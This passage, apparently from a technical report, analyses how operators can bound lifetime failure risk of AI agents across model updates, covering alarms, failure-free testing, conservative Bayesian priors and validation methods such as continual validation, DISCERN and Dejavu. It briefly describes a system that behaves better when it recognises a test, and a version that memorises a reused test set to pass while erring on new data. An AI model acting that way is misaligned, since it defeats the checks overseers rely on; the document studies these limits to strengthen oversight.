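The table applies this to the payment agent. Each row assumes a betting test with a threshold of 20 that starts when the rise starts and is tuned to the size of the rise. It also assumes the clerk's miss rate stays at one in 10,000 and the operator stops the agent at the alarm.

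| Rise in the agent's error rate | Average time to alarm | Near misses by then | Risk taken by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,630 days | 195 | 1.9% |
| Twofold | 84 days | 17 | 0.17% |
| Tenfold | 2.7 days | 2.7 | 0.03% |
| Hundredfold | 3 hours | 1.2 | 0.01% |

Small rises use up more of the budget before the alarm than large ones do. A 20% rise takes longer to detect than the system's 1,000-day life. If it lasts that whole time, it brings the lifetime risk to 1.2%, and the operator would probably exceed the budget without any alarm. An operator who wants to stay within 1% therefore has to start with a failure rate somewhat below one in a billion, to leave room for rises too small to detect.

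The last column follows from the number of near misses. Each wrong draft carries a one-in-10,000 chance of failure, however often errors occur, so the 1% budget corresponds to 100 wrong drafts. The operator can subtract each one from the budget as long as c stays the same.

After a large rise in the failure rate, the agent can use more of its risk budget during the response than before detection. After a hundredfold rise, it uses a tenth of its budget every day, so leaving it running during a ten-day investigation would use all of it. An alarm does not identify the cause. *CENTRY* proposes inferring from the system's behaviour whether the data, the hardware or the model is the likely source, and adjusting that component. *Beyond Component Testing* lists four possible responses: blocking the action, returning to an earlier version, reducing what the system may do, and escalating to a person.

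Responding to an alarm automatically saves time but does not always help. After an alarm, Saeed and colleagues raised the confidence their models needed to answer. On a test of general knowledge, the share of streams that exceeded a 10% error limit fell from 98% to 44% with the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% with the larger one. On a test that included requests outside the listed options, the smaller model's share rose from 20% to 38%.

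### Average error rates and the chance of ever failing

Some methods adapt to changing data without any alarm. *Adaptive conformal inference* applies to models that give a set of possible answers, where an error means that the set leaves out the right one. The method adjusts how much error it aims for after every step:

a_(t+1) = a_t + γ(α − e_t)

Here a_t is the method's target error rate at step t, α is the long-run target, γ controls the size of the adjustments, and e_t is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. An error lowers a_t, which makes the next sets larger, and a correct set raises it slightly.

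Adding up the adjustments over n steps gives:

total errors = αn + (a_1 − a_(n+1))/γ

If the aim falls to zero or below, the method includes every answer, so no error is possible. If it reaches 1, the method includes none. The aim therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and the last term cannot grow with n. The average error rate approaches α however the data change, even if an attacker chooses them.

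This guarantee does not limit the chance of ever failing. Suppose the target is one error in a billion steps and the aim starts at that rate. The formula then allows at most one error in 10 million steps, but the chance of that error can be as high as 100%. After the error, the aim drops below zero, and the method includes every answer for the next billion steps. For a payment agent, this would mean one disastrous payment, after which people would have to make every decision for the rest of the system's life.

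Controlling an average suits errors that people can tolerate and correct, such as near misses. If the operator handed all payments to a person for ten days after each wrong draft, the agent could make at most about 100 wrong drafts in its 1,000-day life, however much its error rate rose. If the clerk missed one wrong draft in 10,000, the lifetime risk would be at most about 1%. However, even at its original error rate, the agent would be out of use about half the time.

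## What past safe operation shows about an updated system

The operator in the running example has replaced the model after 4 million steps without a failure. The value of that record as evidence about the new version depends on how much it showed about the old version and how much of that still holds after the update.

### The failure-free testing rule

Suppose a version passes n independent test steps without a failure, and the operator wants to conclude that its failure rate is below ε. If the rate were ε or higher, the chance of passing all n steps would be at most (1 − ε)^n. The operator chooses an error probability δ (delta) and tests until this chance is no greater than δ. Since ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε when ε is small, the number of steps needed is

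n ≈ ln(1/δ) / ε

For δ = 5%, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so showing that the failure rate is below a limit of one in a billion takes about 3 billion failure-free steps. That is 300 times the system's whole life, or more than 800 years at 10,000 steps a day. Accepting weaker proof helps little, because even δ = 50% takes 693 million steps. The 4 million steps on record show, with 95% confidence, only that the old rate was below about 0.75 in a million, which is 750 times the limit.

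An AI developer can run simulated steps in parallel much faster than an aircraft can fly test hours, so 3 billion tests may be feasible. But the rule applies only if the tests represent real use. A simulation that leaves out a situation occurring once in 100 million steps can miss a fault that puts the system over its risk budget.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argued that nobody can establish very low failure rates by observing a system before it enters service. They considered an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate. After t_0 hours without a failure, this observer gives the system a probability of t_0/(t_0 + t) of running another t hours without one. This probability is one half when t equals t_0, so the system must first run a billion hours without a failure to have an even chance of running a billion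 more.

By the same formula, a system that has run 4 million steps without a failure has a 40% chance of completing the remaining 6 million without one, even if the operator changes nothing. Staying within the remaining risk budget of 0.6% requires a 99.4% chance, which would take a record of nearly a billion steps without a failure.

The rest of the confidence has to come from what people knew before the test. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that this knowledge is usually strong enough. If a development method has succeeded in all of n projects, an observer with no prior opinion puts the probability that the next project succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 92% after ten successes. They suggested, among other things, designing the software's surroundings so that safety doesn't depend on such a low software failure rate. They noted that under UK nuclear guidance, operators could never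 assume a failure probability lower than one in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software.

### Keeping or discarding the old record

After a change, assessors tend to either reuse all the old evidence or discard all of it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, call this an "all-or-nothing" approach and object to both options.

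IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) suggests that this is too "Draconian", because small changes rarely reduce reliability radically. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) points out that the old system may have many years of operation behind it, and that if this record is discarded, testing before release can replace only a small part of it. An operator who updates every million steps and discards the record each time can never show a failure rate below about three per million steps.

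Carrying over all the confidence earned by an old system to its replacement can be disastrous. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, recall the Ariane 5 rocket, whose designers reused an inertial platform from Ariane 4. The platform had worked on the older rocket, but the new one was more demanding than expected. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, put the chance that the first version of Ariane 5's control system would destroy the rocket at 100%. According to Littlewood and Strigini, even a repair can do unlimited harm, and the only way to become confident in the repaired software is to run it for a long time without a failure.

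For a limit of one in a billion, the choice between these policies makes little difference, because keeping all 4 million steps provides only about 0.13% of the 3 billion that the testing rule requires. To be of much use, the old record has to support some further belief about the new version.

### Reasoning from the worst prior

*Bayesian inference* starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it as evidence arrives. When there are too few tests to measure the rate in question, the prior largely determines the conclusion. Assessors often choose the prior's shape for mathematical convenience and could not defend its details.

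Researchers at City, University of London developed *conservative Bayesian inference*, which requires the assessor to state only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, such as an 80% probability that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. The assessor then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable conclusion.

Salako and colleagues give an example about self-driving cars. The assessor is 90% confident that the cars cause at most one fatality in 10 billion miles, and wants to be 95% confident that they cause at most one in 100 million, which is about the average for human drivers in the US. The worst prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly one in 10 billion and the other 10% just above one in 100 million. If that 10% were at a much higher rate, testing would rule it out sooner. After n miles without a fatality, the odds in favour of the claim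 are

odds = (0.9/0.1) × ((1 − 10^−10)/(1 − 10^−8))^n

The odds reach 19 to 1, or 95%, after 75.5 million miles. The testing rule, which uses no prior belief, requires about 300 million miles. With a limit of one failure in a billion steps and the same 90% initial confidence, here in a rate ten times below the limit, the running example would need about 830 million failure-free steps to reach 95%.

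Using the worst prior protects an assessor from unjustified beliefs, but poor records can still mislead them. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that record when a safety monitor was wrong but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. They found that assessors who tried to use these logs cautiously could still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

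### When the new version is probably no worse

Littlewood and colleagues applied this method to a system that replaces an older one. Suppose the assessor knows the old version's failure rate, p_A, and has confidence c in a *no-worse-than claim*, which states that the new version's rate, p_B, is no higher. In the worst case, p_B equals p_A with probability c, and with probability 1 − c the new version fails on every step. Its expected failure probability is then

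c × p_A + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − p_A)c

If p_A is one in a billion and c is 99%, the bound is about 1%, or 10 million times the old rate. Almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Even if c is 100%, the bound only falls to p_A, because the new version may be just as likely to fail as the old one.

The 1% is the chance that the next step fails. It does not recur at every step, because a version that always fails would fail its first test. After n failure-free tests, the worst remaining case is a version with a failure rate of about 1/n, low enough to have had a fair chance of passing. The bound on the next step's failure probability is then roughly p_A + (1 − c)/(e × c × n), by the same trade-off that produced Bishop's bound for a hidden software fault.

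A lifetime budget limits the risk over all the remaining steps, which needs a separate calculation. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst cases for this kind of quantity, the probability that software will keep operating without failure. The table gives both bounds for the running example, with p_A at one in a billion and c at 99%. Each entry uses its own worst-case prior.

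| Failure-free tests of the new version | Highest chance that the next step fails | Highest risk over the remaining 6 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 3.7 in a million | 1.6% |
| 1 million | 4.7 in a billion | 1.2% |
| 6 million | 1.6 in a billion | 0.85% |
| 60 million | 1.1 in a billion | 0.63% |

Passing the first thousand tests makes the estimated risk of failure on the next step thousands of times lower, but hardly changes the estimated risk over all the remaining steps. A version that fails on average once in 100,000 steps would probably pass a thousand tests and then almost certainly fail within 6 million steps. To reduce the longer-term risk much, the operator needs to run about as many tests as there are steps remaining.

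No row meets the remaining budget of 0.6%, because the old failure rate alone uses all of it. If the old rate had been half as high, 6 million failure-free tests would bring the total down to about 0.55%. The testing rule alone would require billions of tests, so a well-founded claim that the updated system is no worse than the old one can greatly reduce the testing needed.

In practice, nobody knows the old rate exactly. If the assessor has a doubt α about whether the old rate was at or below p_A, the two doubts add up, and the bound before testing becomes 1 − (c − α)(1 − p_A). In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, p_A is one in a thousand, α is 1% and c is 90%, which gives a bound of 11%. Ten failure-free tests reduce it to 0.5% and a thousand reduce it to 0.104%, but no number of tests takes it below 0.1%, because the assessor's stated beliefs always allow for the possibility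 that the old system's failure rate was exactly p_A and the new system's rate is the same.

The assessor can remove this floor if they have some justified confidence that the old system had no relevant fault. Bishop and colleagues find such confidence plausible for very simple systems, but not generally for the control functions of self-driving cars, which are complex and rely on machine learning. It might be plausible for the small program that enforces a payment agent's list of approved recipients, but hardly for the model that drafts the payments.

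### Where the confidence comes from

Everything in the table depends on c, and Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had expressed it as a number. They suggest that 50% is a cautious value for a bug fix, since programmers succeed more often than they make things worse. Adding an independent safety check to an otherwise unchanged system justifies a much higher value, but not certainty, because the check may introduce a design fault of its own.

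Retraining a model is harder to defend than either of these. Usama and Qadir found that updates often changed decisions far from the ones the developer meant to change. A developer could instead argue from its record of past updates. But by Littlewood and Strigini's formula for past successes, a 99% probability that the next update is no worse requires 98 earlier updates, all known to have been no worse. When the failure rate is near one in a billion, establishing this for even one update is as hard as the operator's original problem of showing that the rate is that low.

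### Why the old system's distribution is an optimistic prior

Suppose an assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, and past experience supports a full distribution for the old version's failure rate. Using that distribution as the prior for the new version is cautious before any tests, but Littlewood and colleagues proved that it becomes optimistic once the new version starts to pass tests.

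An improvement can turn an obviously bad system into one whose faults are harder to find. Suppose the old version had a 90% chance of having a failure rate of one in 10 billion steps and a 10% chance of having a rate of one in a thousand. If the new version has the same two possible rates, a million failure-free test steps practically rule out the higher one, and the expected failure rate falls to about one in 10 billion.

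But suppose the update reduced the failure rate to one in a million if the old version was bad. The new version is then certainly no worse than the old one, yet a bad version now has a 37% chance of passing a million tests. If the new version passes, there is still a 4% chance that it is bad, and its expected failure rate is about 39 in a billion, hundreds of times the shortcut's estimate.

The error is smaller when the distribution is smooth. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the old system's average failure probability is about 1 in 1,000. After 100,000 failure-free tests of a replacement that is certainly no worse, the shortcut gives a failure probability of about 9 in a million, while the true worst case is 26 in a million.

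### When a longer record lowers confidence

Under some claims that a new version is no worse than the old one, more safe operation of the old version eventually lowers confidence in the new one, although it ought to raise it. In Salako and colleagues' driving example, a company has tested its cars in one city and wants to use them in another. At first, safe miles in the first city reduce the number of miles it needs to drive in the second. If the company is 95% confident that the second city is no more dangerous than the first, this benefit peaks at around half a billion safe miles in the first city. Beyond that, each safe mile there lowers the worst-case confidence in the cars' safety in the second city.

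This happens because the claim allows a small probability that the cars are extremely safe in the first city but just short of the required standard in the second. A very long clean record is likely in that case, so seeing one makes the case more probable. The claim limits only the overall probability that the cars are less safe in the second city, and this could still happen mainly when the first city's failure rate is very low.

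Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues avoid the problem with a stronger belief, which they call *unconditional improvement*: the probability that the new system is no worse than the old one is φ (phi), whatever the old system's true failure rate. An added safety monitor can justify this belief, because it should remove some failures and create none, however good the original system was. Confidence in the new system then never falls as the old system's clean record grows. But without tests of the new system, even an endless clean record can guarantee a confidence of only φ.

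A separately developed replacement usually supports only the weaker belief. If the old version was exceptionally safe partly by luck, its successor may be less safe, as in the earlier example where each update has a new, randomly drawn failure rate. A retrained model is probably in between, since it keeps much of the old one's behaviour but no design rule prevents it from failing where the old one didn't.

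### How much winter driving counts in summer

In August 2026, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues worked out how much old evidence it takes to replace a given amount of new evidence for a self-driving car that has operated in a city in autumn and winter and is about to operate there in spring and summer. The car and the roads stay the same, but the share of adverse scenarios, such as heavy traffic in poor light, drops from 14% to 9%. On that basis, the assessor is 90% confident that the second period is no more dangerous than the first. The assessor is also 80% confident, for each period, that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000, and wants to show that it fails in at most one in 1,000 in the second.

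In this example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios are worth about 120 summer ones. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the guaranteed confidence is 84.4% without winter evidence and about 89.9% with the 1,000 winter scenarios. The benefit levels off as the winter record grows, because the assessor's initial beliefs limit how much winter evidence can contribute.

The 90% figure is a judgement motivated by the difference in adverse scenarios, not calculated from it. The software in the example also stays the same, and the paper leaves updates to future work. If the same exchange rate applied to the running example, the old version's 4 million steps would count as 480,000 steps by the new one. But there is no reason to expect the same rate for a retrained model and a limit a million times stricter.

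### Extending deployment in stages

Airlines start flying new aircraft long before anyone has enough evidence for the fleet's whole life. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, offer an explanation of why this can be reasonable. An aircraft type may make about a thousand test flights before certification, while its fleet may eventually make 100 million to a billion flights. Let P be the probability that the software has no dangerous fault, and let q be its failure probability per flight if it has one. Then

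chance of n flights without a failure = P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n

The first term does not shrink as n grows. If P is high, the test flights add enough confidence for the first six months, when only a few aircraft are in service. Those six months then provide evidence for the next period, when the fleet is larger.

Bishop and colleagues calculated how quickly such a deployment can grow, assuming the worst possible distribution for q. If P is 90%, a system that has operated without a mishap has at least a 94% chance of completing five times as much further operation without one. At 10,000 steps a day, 100 days without a mishap would support another 500 days, or 5 million steps. If use grew tenfold, the system would complete those steps in only 50 days. For a car factory that adds vehicles at a constant rate, one year without a mishap supports about another year and a half. An AI developer can add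 users much faster than a factory can add cars, so it has to limit growth deliberately.

The less risk each extension is allowed, the shorter it has to be. To keep an extension's risk within 1%, P must be 98% if the extension is five times as long as the past record, and 96% if it is the same length. If P is only 53%, each extension can add only 4% to the record.

These limits apply to one extension at a time. Over the whole deployment, the risk can approach 1 − P, so an operator with a P of 96% may be accepting a lifetime risk of nearly 4%, however small each stage is. To stay within a 1% lifetime budget, the operator needs a P close to 99% at the start, or failure-free tests on the scale of the whole deployment.

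The public bears this risk while the evidence accumulates. The talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022) raises this objection about self-driving cars, including against arguments that rely on software being "probably perfect", and extends it to the phased release of updates. It proposes building the safety argument in stages instead of relying on miles driven. A phased release can still reduce the real risk if near misses reveal a problem while few people use the system. The formula leaves out this benefit because it counts only mishaps.

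An update can make past safe operation weaker evidence of future safety, because the calculation assumes an unchanging failure rate. Bishop and colleagues accept that, for frequently upgraded cars, this assumption holds only for short periods between upgrades. With P at 90%, the running example's 4 million clean steps would support 20 million more, well beyond the planned retirement. If the operator discards that record and the new version has passed 1,000 test steps, those steps support only 5,000 more, or half a day's use. The operator would then need five successive extensions to cover the remaining 6 million steps.

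The operator could still count the old version's safe operation as evidence by showing convincingly that the update did not reduce safety. Bishop and colleagues note that evidence from earlier versions could then understate the updated system's safety but not overstate it. In 2022 they had not yet worked out how to combine staged deployment with an uncertain claim that the new version is no worse than the old one. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper cites later work that combines evidence from before a change with prior confidence that the system is free of faults. But if the operator is only 99% confident that the update did not reduce safety, then however long the old version ran safely, the remaining doubt can raise the lifetime risk by up to one percentage point, which is as much as the whole original budget.

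## Certifying a long series of updates

An operator who cannot justify much confidence that an update is harmless can test each new version from scratch and deploy it only if the results support certifying that its failure rate is below a stated limit. A test will occasionally pass a version that exceeds the limit, and each update adds another chance of this. A correctly certified version can also fail, because its failure rate is low but not zero. These two risks need separate budgets, although they are easy to confuse because both are small probabilities that add up over the updates.

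### The bound for both budgets

Let version k run for at most n_k steps under a certificate that its failure rate is at most ε_k. Let δ_k be the largest chance that the test passes version k if its true rate is above ε_k. Then

lifetime risk ≤ (δ_1 + δ_2 + …) + (n_1 ε_1 + n_2 ε_2 + …)

The chance that at least one certificate is false is at most the first sum, just as the lifetime risk is at most the sum of the risks at each step. If every certificate is true, version k fails with probability at most ε_k on each of its n_k steps, so together the versions add at most the second sum to the lifetime risk. The developer may use all earlier results to design each update, provided that the bound δ_k holds whatever happened before.

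The first sum limits the chance of ever issuing a false certificate, and the second limits the risk from operating correctly certified versions. Suppose that each of ten versions runs for a million steps with a certified failure rate of at most one in a billion per step, and that each test has a 0.01% chance of passing a bad version. The first sum is then 0.1% and the second is 1%, so correctly certified versions alone can use the whole budget in the running example.

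If the series of updates has no planned end, the developer can keep the first sum finite by allowing each new test a smaller chance of issuing a false certificate. The second sum still grows, because each further version that runs for a million steps at one failure per billion steps adds another 0.1% to it, even if the operator never issues a false certificate.

The share of certified versions that are bad can also differ from δ_k. Suppose a developer submits 900 bad candidates and 100 good ones to a test that passes 5% of bad versions and all good ones. About 45 bad versions and 100 good ones pass, so nearly a third of the certificates are false.

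### Why a fixed confidence level fails

If every candidate is bad and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one has passed after G updates is 1 − 0.95^G. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, point out that this chance exceeds one half after 14 updates. If the confidence per update is raised to 99.5%, so that each bad candidate has a 0.5% chance of passing, it exceeds one half after 139 updates.

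Few developers produce only bad candidates. If one candidate in ten is bad, a test at 95% confidence approves a bad version in 0.5% of updates, and the chance of having approved at least one exceeds one half after 139 updates. A company that changes its prompts or tools every week would make that many updates in less than three years.

The usual remedy is to fix a total error probability δ for the system's whole life and give each update a shrinking share of it. Sun and colleagues use a version of the schedule

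δ_r = 6δ / (π² r²)

for the r-th update. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, the shares add up to δ however many updates there are. The first update gets 61% of δ, the second 15% and the tenth 0.6%. Rejected candidates use up their shares too. Otherwise a developer could resubmit after every refusal at the same error probability until something passed.

Smaller shares δ_r require surprisingly few extra tests. Under the failure-free testing rule, the number of tests is ln(1/δ_r)/ε, and ln(1/δ_r) grows by only 1.4 each time r doubles. Controlling the operating risk in an endless series takes many more tests, because its limits ε_r must also shrink. The table assumes that every version runs for a million steps and that each of the two sums gets half of a 1% budget.

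| Update | Failure-free tests, limit fixed at 0.5 in a billion | Failure-free tests, limit shrinking like δ_r |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 11.6 billion | 1.9 billion |
| 10th | 20.8 billion | 342 billion |
| 1,000th | 39 billion | 6.5 quadrillion |

With the fixed limit, the budget for operation runs out after ten versions. The shrinking limit keeps it from ever running out, but the thousandth version then needs more than 3 million times as many tests as the first, compared with only about three times as many under the fixed limit.

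A planned retirement date avoids this growth. If the system will take 10 million steps in total, a per-step risk limit of 0.5 in a billion keeps the operating risk within 0.5%, whether the operator divides those steps among ten versions or a thousand.

### Continual validation

In October 2026, Sun and colleagues used such a schedule in a method they call *continual validation*. It applies to AI analysts, agents that analyse data and reach a decision, such as whether to launch a product. The method controls the *Type I error rate*, the probability that the analyst says yes when the truth is no. Updates can change this rate drastically. They cite an agent whose error rate rose from 8.2% to 78.0%, against a target of 10%, when Claude Haiku 3.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 3.5 as its model.

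For each proposed update, a program called the validator works through the following steps:

1. It freezes the new version, including the model, prompts, tools and decision thresholds.
2. It simulates new datasets for a range of scenarios in which the right answer is no.
3. It runs the new version and a fixed reference analysis on the same datasets.
4. For each scenario, it calculates an upper bound on the new version's error rate. The bound has at most a δ_r chance of being too low.
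5. It approves the update if every bound is at or below a set level. Otherwise the current version stays in service.

The theorem states that the chance of ever approving a version whose error rate exceeds the set level in any tested scenario is at most δ. The proof is short. A bad version exceeds the level in at least one particular scenario, and it can pass only if the bound for that scenario is too low. This has a probability of at most δ_r, even if there are hundreds of scenarios, and adding up over the updates gives δ. (A small part of δ covers possible errors in the bounds for the reference analysis.)

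The theorem holds no matter who proposes the updates or why. The validator freezes each version before drawing the data to test it, so even an adversary who has seen every earlier result cannot tailor a version to that data.

In their experiments, Sun and colleagues set δ at 0.5% and required an error rate of at most 4.52% in validation. Any single decision then has at most a 5% chance of being a wrong yes. Up to 4.52% comes from errors by a correctly approved version, and the rest comes from the chance that the version was falsely approved.

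Running the reference analysis on the same datasets greatly reduces the simulation needed, because the validator only has to measure how often the new version adds a yes. If the new version never adds one, the first update needs 1,414 datasets per scenario, compared with 28,008 without the reference, and the thousandth needs 4,050. The reference also stays the same, so small losses cannot accumulate from one version to the next.

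Sun and colleagues tested the method on two simulated applications. In one, an agent decides whether a test drug delivers its active substance to the body in the same way as a reference drug. In the other, an agent decides whether to launch a new feature in a shopping app after a 14-day experiment. Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the developer and, in each of ten rounds, proposed an update to increase the agent's *power*, its chance of saying yes when that is the correct answer. The table gives the share of 20 runs in which each approval method ever deployed a version with an error rate above 5%.

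| Approval method | Drug studies | Product launches |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy every update | 100% | 60% |
| Deploy if power has demonstrably improved | 100% | 95% |
| Test on one fixed set of simulated studies | 20% | 0% |
| Choose only among settings tested at the start | 0% | 0% |
| Continual validation | 0% | 0% |

Without validation, the error rate reached 9.8% in the drug studies and 18.3% in the product launches. With continual validation, it was at most 4.5% and 4.4%, respectively. For product launches, requiring an improvement in power was worse than no check, and one version reached an error rate of 81.7%. An update can meet that requirement by approving more often in general, including when approval is wrong.

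Continual validation kept 82% and 96% of the power that the same developer achieved with an ideal judge that knew every version's true error rate. Choosing among settings tested at the start was equally safe but kept only 52% and 80%, because it could not approve new decision rules. In one run, the developer proposed checking the product data every day, which would have raised the error rate to 17%. After the validator rejected this, the developer came up with a rule that allowed early launches only on very strong evidence and compensated with a stricter final threshold.

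The guarantee covers only the scenarios that the validator simulates. When Sun and colleagues tried the approved drug-study versions on 690 other scenarios, at least 666 stayed within 5%, and the worst reached 5.8%. The theorem also assumes that a version cannot tell simulated studies from real ones. A system that behaved better whenever it recognised a test could pass every time, so its certificates would not show how it behaves in real studies.

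All of this concerns the first budget. An analyst whose certificates are all correct may still wrongly say yes in up to 4.52% of cases where the answer is no. Over 100 such cases, the chance of at least one wrong yes can reach 99%. Sun and colleagues limit the long-run share of wrong decisions but not the chance of ever making one. This is common in data analysis, but a lifetime risk budget for catastrophes has to limit the chance of even one.

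### Labelling only the disagreements

Continual validation relies on simulated cases with known answers. If people have to supply the answers, labelling can cost more than running the tests. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) describes DISCERN, a method that reduces this cost when testing whether a new version makes more errors than the one it replaces.

If two versions make the same decision on an input, they are both right or both wrong, so their error rates can differ only because of inputs on which they disagree. The operator can find these inputs without knowing the right answers, by running both versions on the same traffic. If the versions disagree on a fraction ρ of inputs, their error rates differ by at most ρ.

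DISCERN uses this fact in two stages. It first maintains an anytime-valid upper bound on the disagreement rate, and if the bound falls below a chosen tolerance, it approves the update without any labels. If the versions disagree too often for that, it requests labels for a random sample of the disagreements and uses them to estimate the difference in error rates. It approves the update once the difference is provably below the tolerance, and raises an alarm once the new version is provably worse.

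DISCERN needs a number of labels proportional to ρ²/ε², where ε is the tolerance. Balachandran proves that no method can do fundamentally better, and that a method that ignores where the versions disagree needs a number proportional to ρ/ε². If the versions disagree on 5% of inputs, DISCERN therefore needs roughly a twentieth as many labels as that method.

Balachandran tested the method on 785 pairs of old and new models. Most were simple classifiers, but 70 pairs were fine-tuned language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. With a tolerance of one percentage point, 56% of the audits that could end in approval did so without any labels. Where the disagreement rate was too high for that, the median audit used 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling every input. In the main experiments, DISCERN detected, within 5,000 inputs, 98.6% of the updates that raised the error rate by two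 points or more, and it raised no alarms about harmless ones. One way of compressing the model, which an engineer might have thought safe, typically lowered accuracy by 14 points.

The method assumes that whether a decision is an error depends only on the decision itself. This excludes open-ended text that a judge has to rate. The choice of which cases to label must also not depend on how they turned out, so an operator who labels a case because a user complained about it loses the guarantee.

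Traffic also has to stay the same during the audit. Under two kinds of artificial drift, DISCERN's 95% range missed the true average difference in 6.4% and 15.9% of runs. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 inputs largely fixed this for gradual drift, but under sudden bursts the range still missed the true difference in 6.5% of windows.

Balachandran covers a series of updates by giving each successive audit a smaller share of the total error probability. This keeps the chance of ever issuing a false certificate within that total, but each certificate still allows a small loss of accuracy. With a tolerance of one point, accuracy can fall by almost ten points over ten updates even if every certificate is correct. This gradual decline is known as bio-creep.

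### Reusing test data after a refusal

Data from real operation can be scarcer than labels. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) addresses this problem for robots and other controllers trained in simulation. Its method, Dejavu, tests each candidate only on records of the controller already in service, so the candidate never acts in the real world before approval.

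The test reweights the records. If the candidate would take a recorded action with probability 0.6 and the current controller took it with probability 0.3, the action counts double. Over a sequence of actions, the weights multiply:

weight = (candidate's probability / current controller's probability), multiplied over all actions so far

The weighted average of the recorded losses, such as the number of times a robot entered a danger zone, estimates what the candidate's average loss would have been. Dejavu approves the candidate if an anytime-valid upper bound on the candidate's average loss is below the limit.

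When a candidate is refused, the current controller stays in service, so the next candidate can start with the same records. Dejavu collects more only if these are not enough. After an approval, it discards the records and starts collecting again with the new controller.

Reusing a set of records is valid under two conditions. Before collecting the records, Dejavu has to fix the error probability of every test it might run on them. The developer must also never use those records, or the results of tests on them, to train or choose a candidate. A developer who alters the next candidate because the last one failed breaks the second condition. Continual validation allows this kind of feedback but requires new data at every update.

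Dejavu also reuses part of the error budget. After an approval, it adds that test's error allowance to the next test's. This preserves the lifetime guarantee because a correct approval leaves the allowance unused, and after a wrong one the guarantee has already failed and cannot fail again. In a long run of approvals, each test's allowance settles at about 65% of the lifetime total instead of shrinking towards zero.

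Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three simulated tasks, which were running under a speed limit, steering around hazards and crossing a frozen lake. A second simulator stood in for the real world, and the training simulator was deliberately too optimistic. In 20 runs of each task, Dejavu stayed within its lifetime guarantee and earned more reward than the two other methods that stayed safe. A method that learned directly in the second simulator earned the most reward but often exceeded the safety limit.

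The guarantee assumes that the environment does not change, that the first controller is safe, and that the weights never exceed a known cap. If the weights exceed the cap, a dangerous candidate can look safer than it is. The records also contain no information about actions that the current controller never takes, so they cannot be used to test an update that gives an AI agent a new tool. Even if every assumption holds, the amount of data required grows at least as fast as one divided by the margin between the candidate's failure rate and the limit. With a limit of half a failure in a billion, the margin can be no larger than the limit itself, so Dejavu would need billions of records.

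### Drift summed over updates

A series of small changes can also take a system far from the version that its developers first examined. Usama and Qadir, who measured how often updates change decisions outside the region declared in advance, also derived a bound on this drift. If the current version and the original make different decisions on an input, at least one update in between must have changed the decision. Therefore:

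share of traffic outside all declared regions where the decision has changed ≤ leakage_1 + leakage_2 + …

Each leakage figure here is a share of all traffic. If every update leaks 5%, the bound reaches 100% after 20 updates and then gives the operator no information.

Usama and Qadir applied four successive updates to each of their two main models. With ordinary training, the final version differed from the original on 19.0% of traffic outside the declared regions for Qwen and 41.1% for Llama. With anchoring, which penalises divergence from the previous version, the figures were 4.3% and 5.8%. Adding up the certified bounds for each anchored update gave 12.0% and 17.6%, about three times the actual drift. Comparing the last version directly with the original gave much tighter bounds of 5.2% and 6.8%. An operator who keeps the original version available can therefore get a tighter bound from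 one direct comparison than from adding up certificates.

Neither calculation covers the declared regions, which grow with every update. After these four updates, these regions contained about 41% of the test traffic.

The certified bound also fails if the operator reuses audit data carelessly. Several updates can share an audit set as long as nobody uses it to train or choose a version. But operators normally use a certificate to decide which version goes into service, and the next update builds on that version. If a version passed partly by chance on the shared inputs, the next audit compares it with its successor on those same inputs.

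Adding up the error probabilities of successive audits does not require the audits to be independent, and Balachandran concludes from this that they can share traffic without losing the lifetime guarantee. However, each audit's error probability assumes that its data did not influence the choice of versions, and reusing traffic can violate this assumption. In an extreme example from Sun and colleagues, a version stores every case in a reused test set and answers those cases exactly as a valid analysis would, but answers yes to everything else. It passes the test but has an error rate of practically 100% on new data.

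Usama and Qadir offer two remedies. The operator can collect new traffic for each update, or reuse traffic and divide the error probability among all the sequences of approvals that could have led to the current version. With four candidates per update, there are more than a million such sequences by the tenth update. But the number of audit inputs depends on the logarithm of the error probability, so reuse requires fewer extra inputs than the number of sequences suggests. For a total error probability of 5%, the tenth audit needs roughly 2.3 times as many inputs as an audit on new traffic, and the hundredth needs about 11 times as many. Reuse may therefore be worthwhile for a short series if traffic is scarce, but not for a long one.

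### Ten versions on a 1% budget

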